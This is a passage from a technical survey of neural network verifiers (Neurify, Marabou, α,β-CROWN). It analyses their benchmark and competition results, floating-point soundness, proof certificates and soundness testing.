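to the training loss for each ReLU, where l and u are the bounds on its sum. The product l·u is negative if the ReLU is unstable and positive if it is stable, so lowering the loss pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. They found that making the weights sparse was enough to turn some intractable verification problems into tractable ones. Encouraging stability then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

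Training for stable ReLUs limits what a network can compute, because a network whose ReLUs are all stable on the input set is linear there. That may be acceptable within a small distance of one image but is too restrictive over a large region such as those in the ACAS Xu properties. A network trained to have stable ReLUs at one ε may also have many unstable ones at a larger ε.

A more basic objection to pruning is that the verifier checks a different network from the original. Suppose someone prunes the second ReLU from the two-input network, leaving y′ = ReLU(x1 + x2), and restricts x2 to values of at most 0. A verifier can immediately prove that the pruned output never exceeds 1. But the original network outputs 2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, so the bound doesn't hold for it.

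The objection doesn't apply if the developers deploy the network they verified and it is still accurate enough. It also doesn't apply to removing ReLUs that are provably inactive on the whole input set, or to replacing provably active ones with the sums they take as input, because neither change affects the network's output on that set.

Otherwise, someone has to bound the difference between the two networks. If their outputs never differ by more than δ on the input set, a proof that the pruned output stays below 2.5 − δ also proves that the original stays below 2.5. But finding δ is itself a verification problem involving both networks. Wurm notes that even deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving a property of the original network.

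## How large a network the tools have handled

The largest network Neurify handled had 10,276 ReLUs. Researchers used Marabou to check the Airbus runway classifier, which had roughly 8,000. Verifiers that run on graphics processors (GPUs) have since proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). All of these tools also fail on much smaller networks when the query is hard, so these figures don't guarantee that a tool can verify every smaller network.

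### Neurify's nine kinds of network

Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on a server with eight processor cores and 256 GB of memory, and gave each query up to one hour. The table lists the nine kinds of network they tested. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude biases.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Weights | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 13,000 | 141 | 37 | 0 |
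| Digits, small | 784 | 48 | 20,000 | 267 | 233 | 0 |
| Digits, medium | 784 | 100 | 42,000 | 271 | 194 | 35 |
| Digits, large | 784 | 1,024 | 670,000 | 322 | 41 | 137 |
| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 4,804 | 170,000 | 476 | 91 | 233 |
| Drebin, small | 545,334 | 100 | 27 million | 458 | 21 | 21 |
| Drebin, medium | 545,334 | 210 | 109 million | 437 | 22 | 41 |
| Drebin, large | 545,334 | 400 | 109 million | 297 | 27 | 176 |
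| DAVE | 30,000 | 10,276 | 80,000 | 80 | 82 | 58 |

The networks rank in almost opposite order by number of ReLUs and by number of weights. DAVE, the self-driving network, has the most ReLUs but only about 80,000 weights, because its convolutional layers reuse the same weights across the image. The largest Drebin network, which detects malware, has 109 million weights but only 400 ReLUs. Nearly all of those weights connect the inputs to the first layer. Only an app's permissions can change during a query, so most of the inputs stay fixed and add a constant to each sum in that layer.

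The share of timeouts doesn't follow either ranking. It was 26% on DAVE, 27% on the large digit network (which has a tenth as many ReLUs as DAVE) and 35% on the large Drebin network. Wang and colleagues chose different properties and ranges of input change for each network, so these percentages can't show how difficulty grows with size.

### The same networks at different values of ε

The next table gives the percentage of images that Neurify proved robust, or safe in DAVE's case, for each value of ε, the largest change allowed to any input value. For each value of ε, Neurify checked 100 images on each digit network and ten on DAVE.

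| Network | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 48 ReLUs | 85 | 73 | 71 | 34 | 4 |
| Digits, 100 ReLUs | 100 | 89 | 68 | 9 | 5 |
| Digits, 1,024 ReLUs | 96 | 87 | 79 | 33 | 27 |
| Digits, 4,804 ReLUs | 100 | 98 | 86 | 1 | 0 |
| DAVE, 10,276 ReLUs | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | not tested |

It is fair to say that Neurify can verify a network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 5, but at ε = 10 it timed out on 90 of the 100 queries. A claim about how large a network a verifier can handle therefore means little without ε and the success rate.

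A low percentage of images proved robust can also result from either a fragile network or a verifier that leaves many queries undecided. Neurify settled every query on the 48-ReLU network, so the 29 images it didn't prove robust at ε = 5 all have real counterexamples. On the 4,804-ReLU network at ε = 10, Neurify found nine counterexamples and left 90 images undecided, and the test doesn't show how many of those 90 are robust.

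Some of Neurify's timeouts were avoidable. On the network with 1,024 ReLUs, it found eight violations at ε = 5 but only six at ε = 10. A counterexample within 5 is also within 10, so if Wang and colleagues used the same images for both, the counterexamples found at ε = 5 would have answered at least two of the 61 queries that timed out at ε = 10.

For DAVE, the small sample adds a lot of uncertainty. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. DAVE's results also depend heavily on the type of change:

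| Change to the image | Size | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pixel values (L-infinity) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| | 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | 80 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| | 90 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| | 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast factor | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| | 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
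| | 1.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Neurify could still prove some brightness properties at 70 and above, because a brightness change varies only one number. As in the refinement test on digits, the largest changes didn't cause the most timeouts.

The totals also depend on the settings tested. Twenty of DAVE's 80 proofs come from contrast changes of 1%. If Wang and colleagues had tested only L-infinity changes, they would have reported 6 proofs from 50 queries.

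### Errors in Neurify's published figures

The summary table in Neurify's paper swaps the numbers of proofs and violations for the convolutional digit network. It lists 91 proofs and 476 violations, but the detailed results for each ε add up to 476 proofs and 91 violations. The detailed results must be right, because proofs become rarer in them as ε grows, as they should.

For Drebin, the mistake appears to be in the detailed table instead. It shows the number of apps labelled safe on the smallest network rising from 0 to 12 as the number of permissions that may be added rises from 10 to 200. That can't happen if the larger sets of permissions include the smaller ones, because giving an attacker more options can't make an app safer. If the two labels are exchanged, the number of apps proved safe falls from 100 to 77, and the counts add up to the 458 in the summary table. The same exchange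 fixes the results for the other two Drebin networks. As printed, the detailed table would mean that adding permissions disguises most of the malware.

The totals for DAVE don't match either. The detailed results cover 200 queries (66 proofs, 79 violations and 55 timeouts), while the summary lists 220. Two more settings of ten images each would explain the difference.

The speed-ups are harder to pin down. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that Neurify is on average 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, and later that it is up to 5,000 times faster. Their measurements on 15 ACAS Xu properties support neither statement:

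| Comparison over the 15 properties | Reluplex vs Neurify | ReluVal vs Neurify |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest speed-up | about 8 | 0.8 |
| Median speed-up | about 1,100 | about 10 |
| Average of the speed-ups | about 14,000 | about 16 |
| Largest speed-up | about 149,000 | 45 |
| Ratio of total times | at least 78 | about 9 |

Some of Reluplex's times are lower limits because it timed out. The largest speed-up was on a property that took Neurify 1.5 seconds and Reluplex about 61 hours. Checking all 15 properties took Reluplex at least 17 days and Neurify a little over five hours, a speed-up by a factor of 78. Neurify spent 85% of its time on a single property, where it was only about seven or eight times faster.

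Wang and colleagues compared Neurify, ReluVal and Reluplex on the digit networks, using 50 images per property and a 20-minute limit. The share of queries that ReluVal and Reluplex could settle fell quickly as ε grew, and Neurify settled a larger share than either throughout.

### Marabou's gains in speed and memory

The main published test of Marabou 2.0 against an older version measures speed rather than the size of network it can handle. Wu and colleagues ran both versions on 745 queries without Gurobi or any other external solver, giving each query one processor core, 8 GB of memory and one hour of processor time.

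Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the earlier version on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB, which also makes it easier to run many queries in parallel on one machine.

The queries came from four applications: infinite loops in robot navigation, traffic sign recognition in haze, neuron activation patterns, and explanations of a digit classifier's decisions. Wu and colleagues don't give the network sizes in their description of the benchmarks. Readers can infer the size only for the activation patterns, which belong to ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each. So we can't tell from this test whether version 2.0 handles larger networks than its predecessor.

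Some of the robot queries show how uneven the gains are. The old version took 1,763 seconds to find one loop, which version 2.0 found in half a second. For one of the robots, the old version timed out on all five queries, while version 2.0 proved all five in 6 to 14 minutes. But two other queries became slower, one going from 17 seconds to 71 and the other from 0.1 seconds to 10.5. Both had a loop to find, and the order in which a solver explores the cases can greatly affect how soon it finds one.

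Most of the networks in the Marabou experiments described earlier have between tens of ReLUs and about a thousand. The Airbus network is much larger, but its small input images made it easier to verify.

### Four years of competition results

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, allows a more direct comparison because every tool gets the same queries. Teams choose between cloud machines that cost about the same, including one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU and one with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

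| Year | Tools ranked | Winner | Marabou | Best tool on a machine without a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | 2nd | Marabou (2nd) |
| 2024 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | 3rd | PyRAT (2nd) |
| 2025 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | did not compete | PyRAT (3rd) |
| 2026 | 13 | α,β-CROWN | did not compete | SuperSimple (9th) |

Marabou had its best result in 2023. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) list it second, ahead of two tools that can use GPUs. Wu and colleagues report that it solved 594 queries, compared with 721 for α,β-CROWN and 452 for NeuralSAT, the next tool after Marabou by that count. The counts partly reflect how many benchmarks each team entered. FastBATLLNN, for example, was built for a single benchmark and solved 32 queries. Marabou's count also needs some caution, because the α,β-CROWN team later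 found that Marabou could give wrong answers on one benchmark, a set of vision transformers.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Marabou performs clearly worse than GPU-based tools, especially on larger networks. They planned to add GPU support to the part of Marabou that computes bounds layer by layer.

Marabou came third in 2024, behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). PyRAT, a French verifier, ran on the same type of machine as Marabou, so Marabou was no longer the highest-ranked tool without a GPU. The 2023 and 2024 reports list the same version of Marabou's code, which suggests that it lost a place because its rivals improved and the benchmarks changed.

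Marabou isn't among the seven tools ranked by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, or among the 13 that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. Neurify is missing from all four years. These absences don't show that either tool would do badly today, because the tables cover only tools that competed.

Tests of PICID, the version of Marabou with clause learning, allow a rough comparison with α,β-CROWN. On 16 processor cores and with a limit of at least 30 minutes per query, PICID settled 895 of 1,080 safeNLP queries and 155 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safeNLP queries with a limit of 20 seconds each, and all 186 ACAS Xu queries in under two minutes each. But PICID works without DeepPoly bounds, so it isn't the version a team would enter in a competition.

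Competition results also depend on tuning. The developers choose settings for each benchmark, whereas an ordinary user has to use the defaults. König, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn, a group centred on Leiden University, took the user's perspective in an independent comparison of verifiers on 79 networks, which included both Marabou and Neurify. They found that no single tool was best on all queries and recommended running several. That is a reason to keep older tools, since a verifier with a lower total can still solve queries that the leader can't.

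### How α,β-CROWN uses a GPU

α,β-CROWN belongs to the same family as Neurify. It bounds the network with linear functions and splits on ReLUs when the bounds are too loose. Two changes let it do nearly all of this work on a GPU.

The "α" stands for adjustable slopes. Neurify and DeepPoly each choose the slope of an unstable ReLU's lower line by a fixed rule, whereas α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes. It computes a bound, calculates how a small change in each slope would affect it, adjusts the slopes to tighten the bound, and repeats. Every set of slopes gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any time. In the two-input network, it could move both slopes from Neurify's 1/2 to 0, which raises the lower limit on y from −1 to the true minimum, 0.

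The "β" stands for multipliers that take account of case splits. Neurify passes each split to a linear solver as an extra constraint, and linear solvers are hard to run efficiently on a GPU. α,β-CROWN instead adds the constraint to the bound itself. Suppose it needs an upper limit on 2·x1 + x2 over the input square, in the case where the first ReLU is inactive, so that x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Ignoring the split gives a limit of 3. But for any β of at least 0,

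2·x1 + x2 ≤ 2·x1 + x2 − β·(x1 + x2),

because the subtracted term is never positive. With β = 1 the right-hand side is just x1, which is at most 1. That is the true maximum in this case, and finding it took no linear solver. α,β-CROWN adjusts β in the same way as the slopes.

The remaining work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which GPUs do very quickly, and a GPU can process many cases of the search at once. For some small networks, α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer solver, as Marabou can.

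Memory matters as well as speed. Neurify expresses each unit in terms of the network's inputs, so DAVE needs up to 10,276 equations with 30,000 coefficients each, or about 300 million numbers (1.2 GB). VGGNet-16, the image classifier with 138 million parameters, has about 13.6 million ReLUs and 150,528 inputs, so its equations would take up roughly 8 terabytes if stored in full. The CROWN methods work backwards from a unit towards the inputs, so they need to store coefficients only for the bounds they are currently computing.

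### What the best tools solved in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, which runs an adversarial attack and then computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases, solved 46%. Nearly half of the queries therefore didn't need the case-splitting search that Marabou and Neurify use.

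For about half of the benchmarks, the next table shows network size and the share of queries that α,β-CROWN solved. "Inputs" means the input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, drone control | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| safeNLP, text classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
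| CORA, digits and photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| NN4Sys, computer systems | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 100% |
| TLLVerifyBench, two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
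| cGAN, image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Network size explains very little about how many queries the tools solved. Most tools did poorly on the smallest networks, which have 275 parameters. PyRAT solved 10% of those queries and NNV 11%, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGGNet-16, yet α,β-CROWN solved a much smaller share of their queries than of VGGNet-16's.

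Some of the largest numbers are also less impressive than they look. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero because their designers rearranged them into ordinary layers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGGNet-16, but Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the input changes these allow. Computing useful bounds for such a network is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that VGGNet-16 is robust to changes large enough to matter.

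A property also counts as "solved" whether a tool proves it or finds a counterexample. All 36 of the traffic sign results are counterexamples, and no tool proved any of those properties. The networks round their weights or signals to +1 or −1, which makes them difficult for methods that rely on smooth slopes.

The solved shares for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, by contrast, probably understate α,β-CROWN's success rate on a random image, because the benchmarks' designers removed the images that a simple bounding method could already verify. One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the designers had also removed images with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of catching a wrong proof on this benchmark.

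α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 queries in the main track. Of these, 190 came from five benchmarks that classify images: the transformers, CIFAR-100, CORA, TinyImageNet and a new one called Challenging Certified Training. Hundreds or thousands of inputs that can all change independently seem to be a bigger obstacle than millions of parameters.

### Time limits on networks trained for verification

The new benchmark has unusually good data on success rates. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six convolutional networks with a method meant to make them easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

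| Images and ε | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

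Here ε is a fraction of the full brightness range, so 2/255 corresponds to ε = 2 in Neurify's digit tests. At that value, widening the CIFAR-10 network more than doubled the timeouts. The undecided images make it unclear which of the two networks is more robust. If all of them were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, but if none were, the standard network would be ahead by almost six percentage points.

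The networks trained for ε = 8/255 cause few timeouts, but they misclassify more than 40% of the unaltered photographs. How easily a network can be verified depends partly on how developers train it, and on photographs, training for verifiability still greatly reduces accuracy.

The competition organisers scale each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100, even if it leaves some queries unsolved. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on this benchmark by solving 38 of 60 queries. Kaulen had deliberately included 18 queries on which α,β-CROWN had already timed out.

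### The gap to large language models

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about one trillion. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16, the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026, and tens of millions of times as many as an ACAS Xu network. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models.

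The vision transformers are a better comparison for large language models than VGGNet-16, because both are transformers. The largest one in the ViT benchmark has 76,000 parameters, while Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many. Its designers limited it to three layers, with three attention heads (the parts that relate different pieces of the input to each other), and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Even so, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than a third of the queries, which allowed pixel values to change by only 1/255.

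The parameter ratio doesn't indicate when verifiers will be able to handle trillion-parameter networks. Some properties of such a network might be easy to prove, as some properties of VGGNet-16 are. But computing even the crudest bounds requires at least one pass through all the weights, and a search may need thousands of such passes.

Researchers have used verifiers alongside language models without verifying the language models themselves. In safeNLP, a language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark shortens to 30 numbers. A small network with 128 ReLUs then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks only this small network. It checks every point in a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, so the proof doesn't cover a new rewording that Sentence-BERT places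 outside the box.

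## How far a "verified" answer can be trusted

Even when the written requirement is exactly what the user intended, an UNSAT answer can mislead in three ways. The verifier may contain a bug. Its arithmetic may round a number in the wrong direction where the proof depends on it. Or the proof may be correct for the network as a mathematical function, while the program that runs the network computes something slightly different.

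### Why theorems about real numbers can fail in a program

The theorems behind Marabou and Neurify treat weights and sums as real numbers. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits and the 64-bit format about sixteen. Because a computer rounds after every step, the order in which it adds terms can change the result.

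Subtracting 2 from the two-input network's output shows the effect. The network then computes z1 + z2 − 2, where z1 and z2 are the ReLU outputs. Their sum never exceeds 2 on the input square, so the new output never exceeds 0. If the computer keeps only three significant digits and the inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.006, the first sum is rounded from 1.006 to 1.01, while the second is 0.994 and needs no rounding.

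- If the program adds z1 and z2 first, it gets 2.004, rounds this to 2.00 and outputs 0.
- If it subtracts 2 from z1 first, it gets −0.99 and outputs 0.004.

The network satisfies the requirement "the output never exceeds 0", but the second program violates it. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can cause a smaller violation of the same kind. When x2 is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, the second order of addition gives about 6 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 0.

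Slides from the car parts manufacturer Continental (2026) show how the order of addition can change the result in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then adding 1 again gives 2⁵³, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 1s first gives the correct answer, 2⁵³ + 2. A processor and a graphics card may add the same terms in different orders.

### Rounding inside the verifier

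A verifier performs this kind of arithmetic millions of times. If it rounds an upper bound down, it can "prove" a false property. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) warns that a floating-point linear solver may also report that a system of constraints has no solution when it has one, or the reverse. Marabou and Neurify both close a branch when a linear solver finds no solution, so missing a solution that exists could produce a false proof.

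Reluplex made the opposite mistake when Wang and colleagues ran it on the ACAS Xu networks for comparison with Neurify. Because of a rounding bug, it returned spurious counterexamples on two safe networks and stopped early. The property being checked was that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score, and Katz and colleagues had reported counterexamples to it in 35 of 36 networks. If the same bug affected Katz and colleagues' runs, two of those 35 weren't real.

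Running the two networks on the proposed inputs would have exposed these errors, but a false UNSAT answer offers no such check.

Neurify guards against floating-point error by rounding outward. After every step in its bound calculations, it rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up, so that the range still contains the exact value. Wang and colleagues write this with the symbols for rounding to whole numbers, but they presumably mean rounding to the nearest numbers the computer can store.

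With outward rounding, the three-digit computer gives the first sum as the range 1.00 to 1.01. Subtracting 2 and adding 0.994 gives −0.006 to 0.004, which contains the true value, 0. The verifier can no longer prove that the output is at most 0, but it can prove that it is at most 0.004. Outward rounding therefore avoids a possible false proof but makes the bounds slightly looser.

Outward rounding doesn't protect every part of Neurify. Neurify sends its linear programs to lp_solve, a separate program that does its own floating-point arithmetic, and relies on lp_solve's answer when it closes a branch. Outward rounding also doesn't help if the code applies a wrong formula.

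### How Marabou proves an UNSAT answer

Marabou can produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this feature in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). If a bug or a rounding error leads Marabou to a wrong conclusion, the certificate should fail the check.

The certificate uses the Farkas lemma, a result about linear constraints. Marabou's linear constraints are a list of equations, each with 0 on the right-hand side, and a lower and upper bound for every variable. Multiplying each equation by some number and adding the results gives a new equation, which any solution must also satisfy. If the bounds force its left-hand side to be negative, it can't equal 0, so there is no solution. According to the lemma, such multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. The list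 of these multipliers, one per equation, is called a Farkas vector and is therefore a complete proof that the constraints have no solution.

Marabou gets these vectors with little extra computation. The simplex method only adds multiples of equations to one another, so Marabou just has to record which multiples it used.

For the query y ≥ 2.5 on the original two-input network, the equations are

1. x1 + x2 − a1 = 0
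2. x1 − x2 − a2 = 0
3. z1 + z2 − y = 0
4. z1 − a1 − s1 = 0
5. z2 − a2 − s2 = 0

where s1 and s2 are the extra variables that are 0 when a ReLU is active. Marabou's search tree had three leaves, and each needs its own vector:

| Leaf | Multipliers | Combined equation | Largest left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | z1 + z2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| First active, second inactive | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | z1 + z2 − y = 0 | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
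| Both active | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2·x1 + s1 + s2 − y = 0 | 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The vectors sit at the leaves of a proof tree that copies the search tree. Every other node records a case split.

Real searches also tighten thousands of bounds, and storing a proof of each would take too much memory. Marabou instead keeps two vectors for each variable, one justifying its current lower bound and one justifying its current upper bound, and updates them as the bounds improve. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, subtracting one vector from the other gives the Farkas vector for the contradiction.

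Some bounds follow from a ReLU rather than from the equations. For example, if a ReLU's input can't be positive, its output must be 0. The certificate records each such deduction as a lemma, along with the rule Marabou applied and the vector that justifies the starting bound.

The checker then works through the tree:

1. It confirms that the root contains the user's query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, and adds the matching constraints to each branch.
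3. It confirms that each lemma follows from one of the permitted rules.
4. At each leaf, it combines the equations with the stored multipliers and confirms that the left-hand side is always negative.

The checker doesn't search or choose where to split. It also never has to divide, so its arithmetic is more stable than Marabou's. Users still have to trust the checker, but it is a far smaller program than Marabou.

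### Results on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested the certificates on 180 ACAS Xu queries, four properties for each of the 45 networks. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 queries, whose proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of them and accepted the rest, more than 99.99%.

That percentage somewhat overstates the result, because a proof holds only if all its leaves do. The checker accepted the whole proof for 97 of the 113 queries, or 86%. Most of the other 16 proofs had only a few leaves that failed the check, but one had many, possibly because its equations contain very small numbers.

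Isac and colleagues then gave the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic. It proved each one UNSAT in under 20 seconds. So Marabou's answers were right, even though some of its certificates were wrong. This also suggests using exact solvers only for the few small cases left over, since they are far too slow on whole networks.

Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the query. But Isac and colleagues had switched off the parts of Marabou whose steps couldn't yet be certified, so the 5.7% probably excludes the slowdown from disabling them.

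### What the certificates leave out

The preprocessor runs before Marabou starts recording its proof, so in the 2022 version a preprocessing mistake could go unnoticed. This gap can be large, since on the two-input example the preprocessor settles the query by itself and leaves nothing for the certificate to prove.

In 2024, certificates still worked with only some of Marabou's features. Wu and colleagues name parallel solving as one of the unsupported features. The unsupported feature that matters most for speed is DeepPoly, Marabou's default bounding method, and support for it was still future work in the latest proof research on Marabou.

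Another missing technique is abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, by Elboher, Isac and colleagues, proposes splitting the certificate into two parts. One would prove the property for the simpler network, and the other would prove that the simplification is sound.

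The checker could also have bugs, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2024). They first proved a version of the Farkas lemma about systems of linear polynomials, which is easier to handle in a theorem prover. They then adapted it to Marabou's queries, with a procedure that converts Marabou's vectors into the form this version needs. The proof minimisation paper described next still lists full support for the proofs of lemmas, the bounds that come from ReLUs, as future work.

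### Making the proofs smaller

Proofs can become very large because they grow with the number of splits and contain every lemma that Marabou records, including those the proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, presented in January 2026) describes how to remove the unneeded lemmas.

When Marabou closes a leaf, the method finds the bounds used in the leaf's contradiction and the lemmas that produced them, then traces back through the lemmas that those depend on. Once Marabou has finished with the part of the tree where a lemma applies, it can delete the lemma if this process never reached it.

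A further step uses the slack in each contradiction to find lemmas the proof doesn't need. In the two-input example, suppose a lemma had lowered the upper limit on z2 from 2 to 1.8. The first leaf's left-hand side would then be at most −0.7. With the original limit it is at most −0.5, which is still negative, so the proof works without the lemma.

On ACAS Xu, removing unused lemmas and then minimising the proof cut its average size from about 302,000 vectors to 53,000. Checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8, while verification time rose from 266 seconds to 295, so producing and checking a proof took less time in total. Across six benchmarks, the best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and increased running time by 7% to 20%.

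The next table gives the number of properties Marabou proved within the time and memory limits:

| Benchmark | Queries | All lemmas kept | Unused lemmas removed | Further minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 | 107 | 104 |
| CORA, digits | 189 | 107 | 118 | 122 |
| SafeNLP, text | 1,080 | 196 | 214 | 219 |
| MaxLeaky, wine types | 177 | 163 | 160 | 162 |

Most of the gain on ACAS Xu came from using less memory. With all lemmas kept, 57 queries ran out of memory at the 16 GB limit. Removing unused lemmas prevented this for all 57, but only 28 of those queries were then solved (25 proofs and 3 counterexamples), and the other 29 timed out after five hours. The further minimisation step uses more time and memory during the search, which may be why it proved slightly fewer ACAS Xu properties than removing unused lemmas alone.

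### Testing verifiers on queries with known answers

Most verifiers don't produce certificates, so researchers have to test them from outside, for example by comparing their answers. DelBugV (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) starts from a query on which two verifiers disagree. Running the network on the proposed counterexample shows which verifier is wrong. DelBugV then shrinks the network while preserving the error, so developers can trace the bug in a small example.

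Comparing the results of different tools won't expose a wrong "verified" answer if none of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool had a counterexample to contradict it. Zhou and colleagues explain that the claim later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

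SoundnessBench addresses this problem with queries that contain planted counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof for one of those queries must be wrong. The queries exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. These three tools come from different groups and include the competition's regular winner, so good results elsewhere don't guarantee soundness.

Zhou and colleagues mixed the planted queries with ordinary ones so that developers couldn't assume every query has a counterexample. The version in the 2025 competition lacked this protection because, as Kaulen and colleagues state, all its queries are SAT. A developer could, in principle, program a tool never to return UNSAT on this benchmark.

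In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built the opposite kind of test, in which the network is known to be robust, so any counterexample a verifier reports must be wrong. They tested five leading verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug. Verifiers need both kinds of test, because a verifier that always returned UNSAT would pass this test, and one that always returned SAT would pass SoundnessBench.

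A consistency test that Liu and Sui published in 2026 checks the verifier's internal bounds instead. Ladner and colleagues describe its use in the tool ACT, which runs the network on sample inputs and compares the resulting values with the bounds it has computed. If a verifier claimed that a1 is at most 1.5 in the two-input network, running the network at x1 = x2 = 1 would give a1 = 2 and expose the error. The test requires no known answer or second verifier, and it can find a wrong bound even when the final answer is right. But it checks only the sampled inputs, so it can miss errors just as ordinary testing can miss counterexamples.

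### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a counterexample that only just violates a property. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property may hold under the original constraints but fail under these relaxed ones, so one tool could prove the property and another find a counterexample, and both could count as correct.

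A query of y ≥ 2.00005 on the two-input network is UNSAT, because y never exceeds 2. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, x1 could be 1.0001, which gives y = 2.0002 and makes the query SAT.

In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly. They then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and sorted the results as follows:

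| Output in the reference run | Points | Can it count against a tool that returned UNSAT? |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the counterexample condition exactly | full | yes |
| Misses it by at most 10⁻⁴ | full | no |
| Misses it by more | penalty | no |

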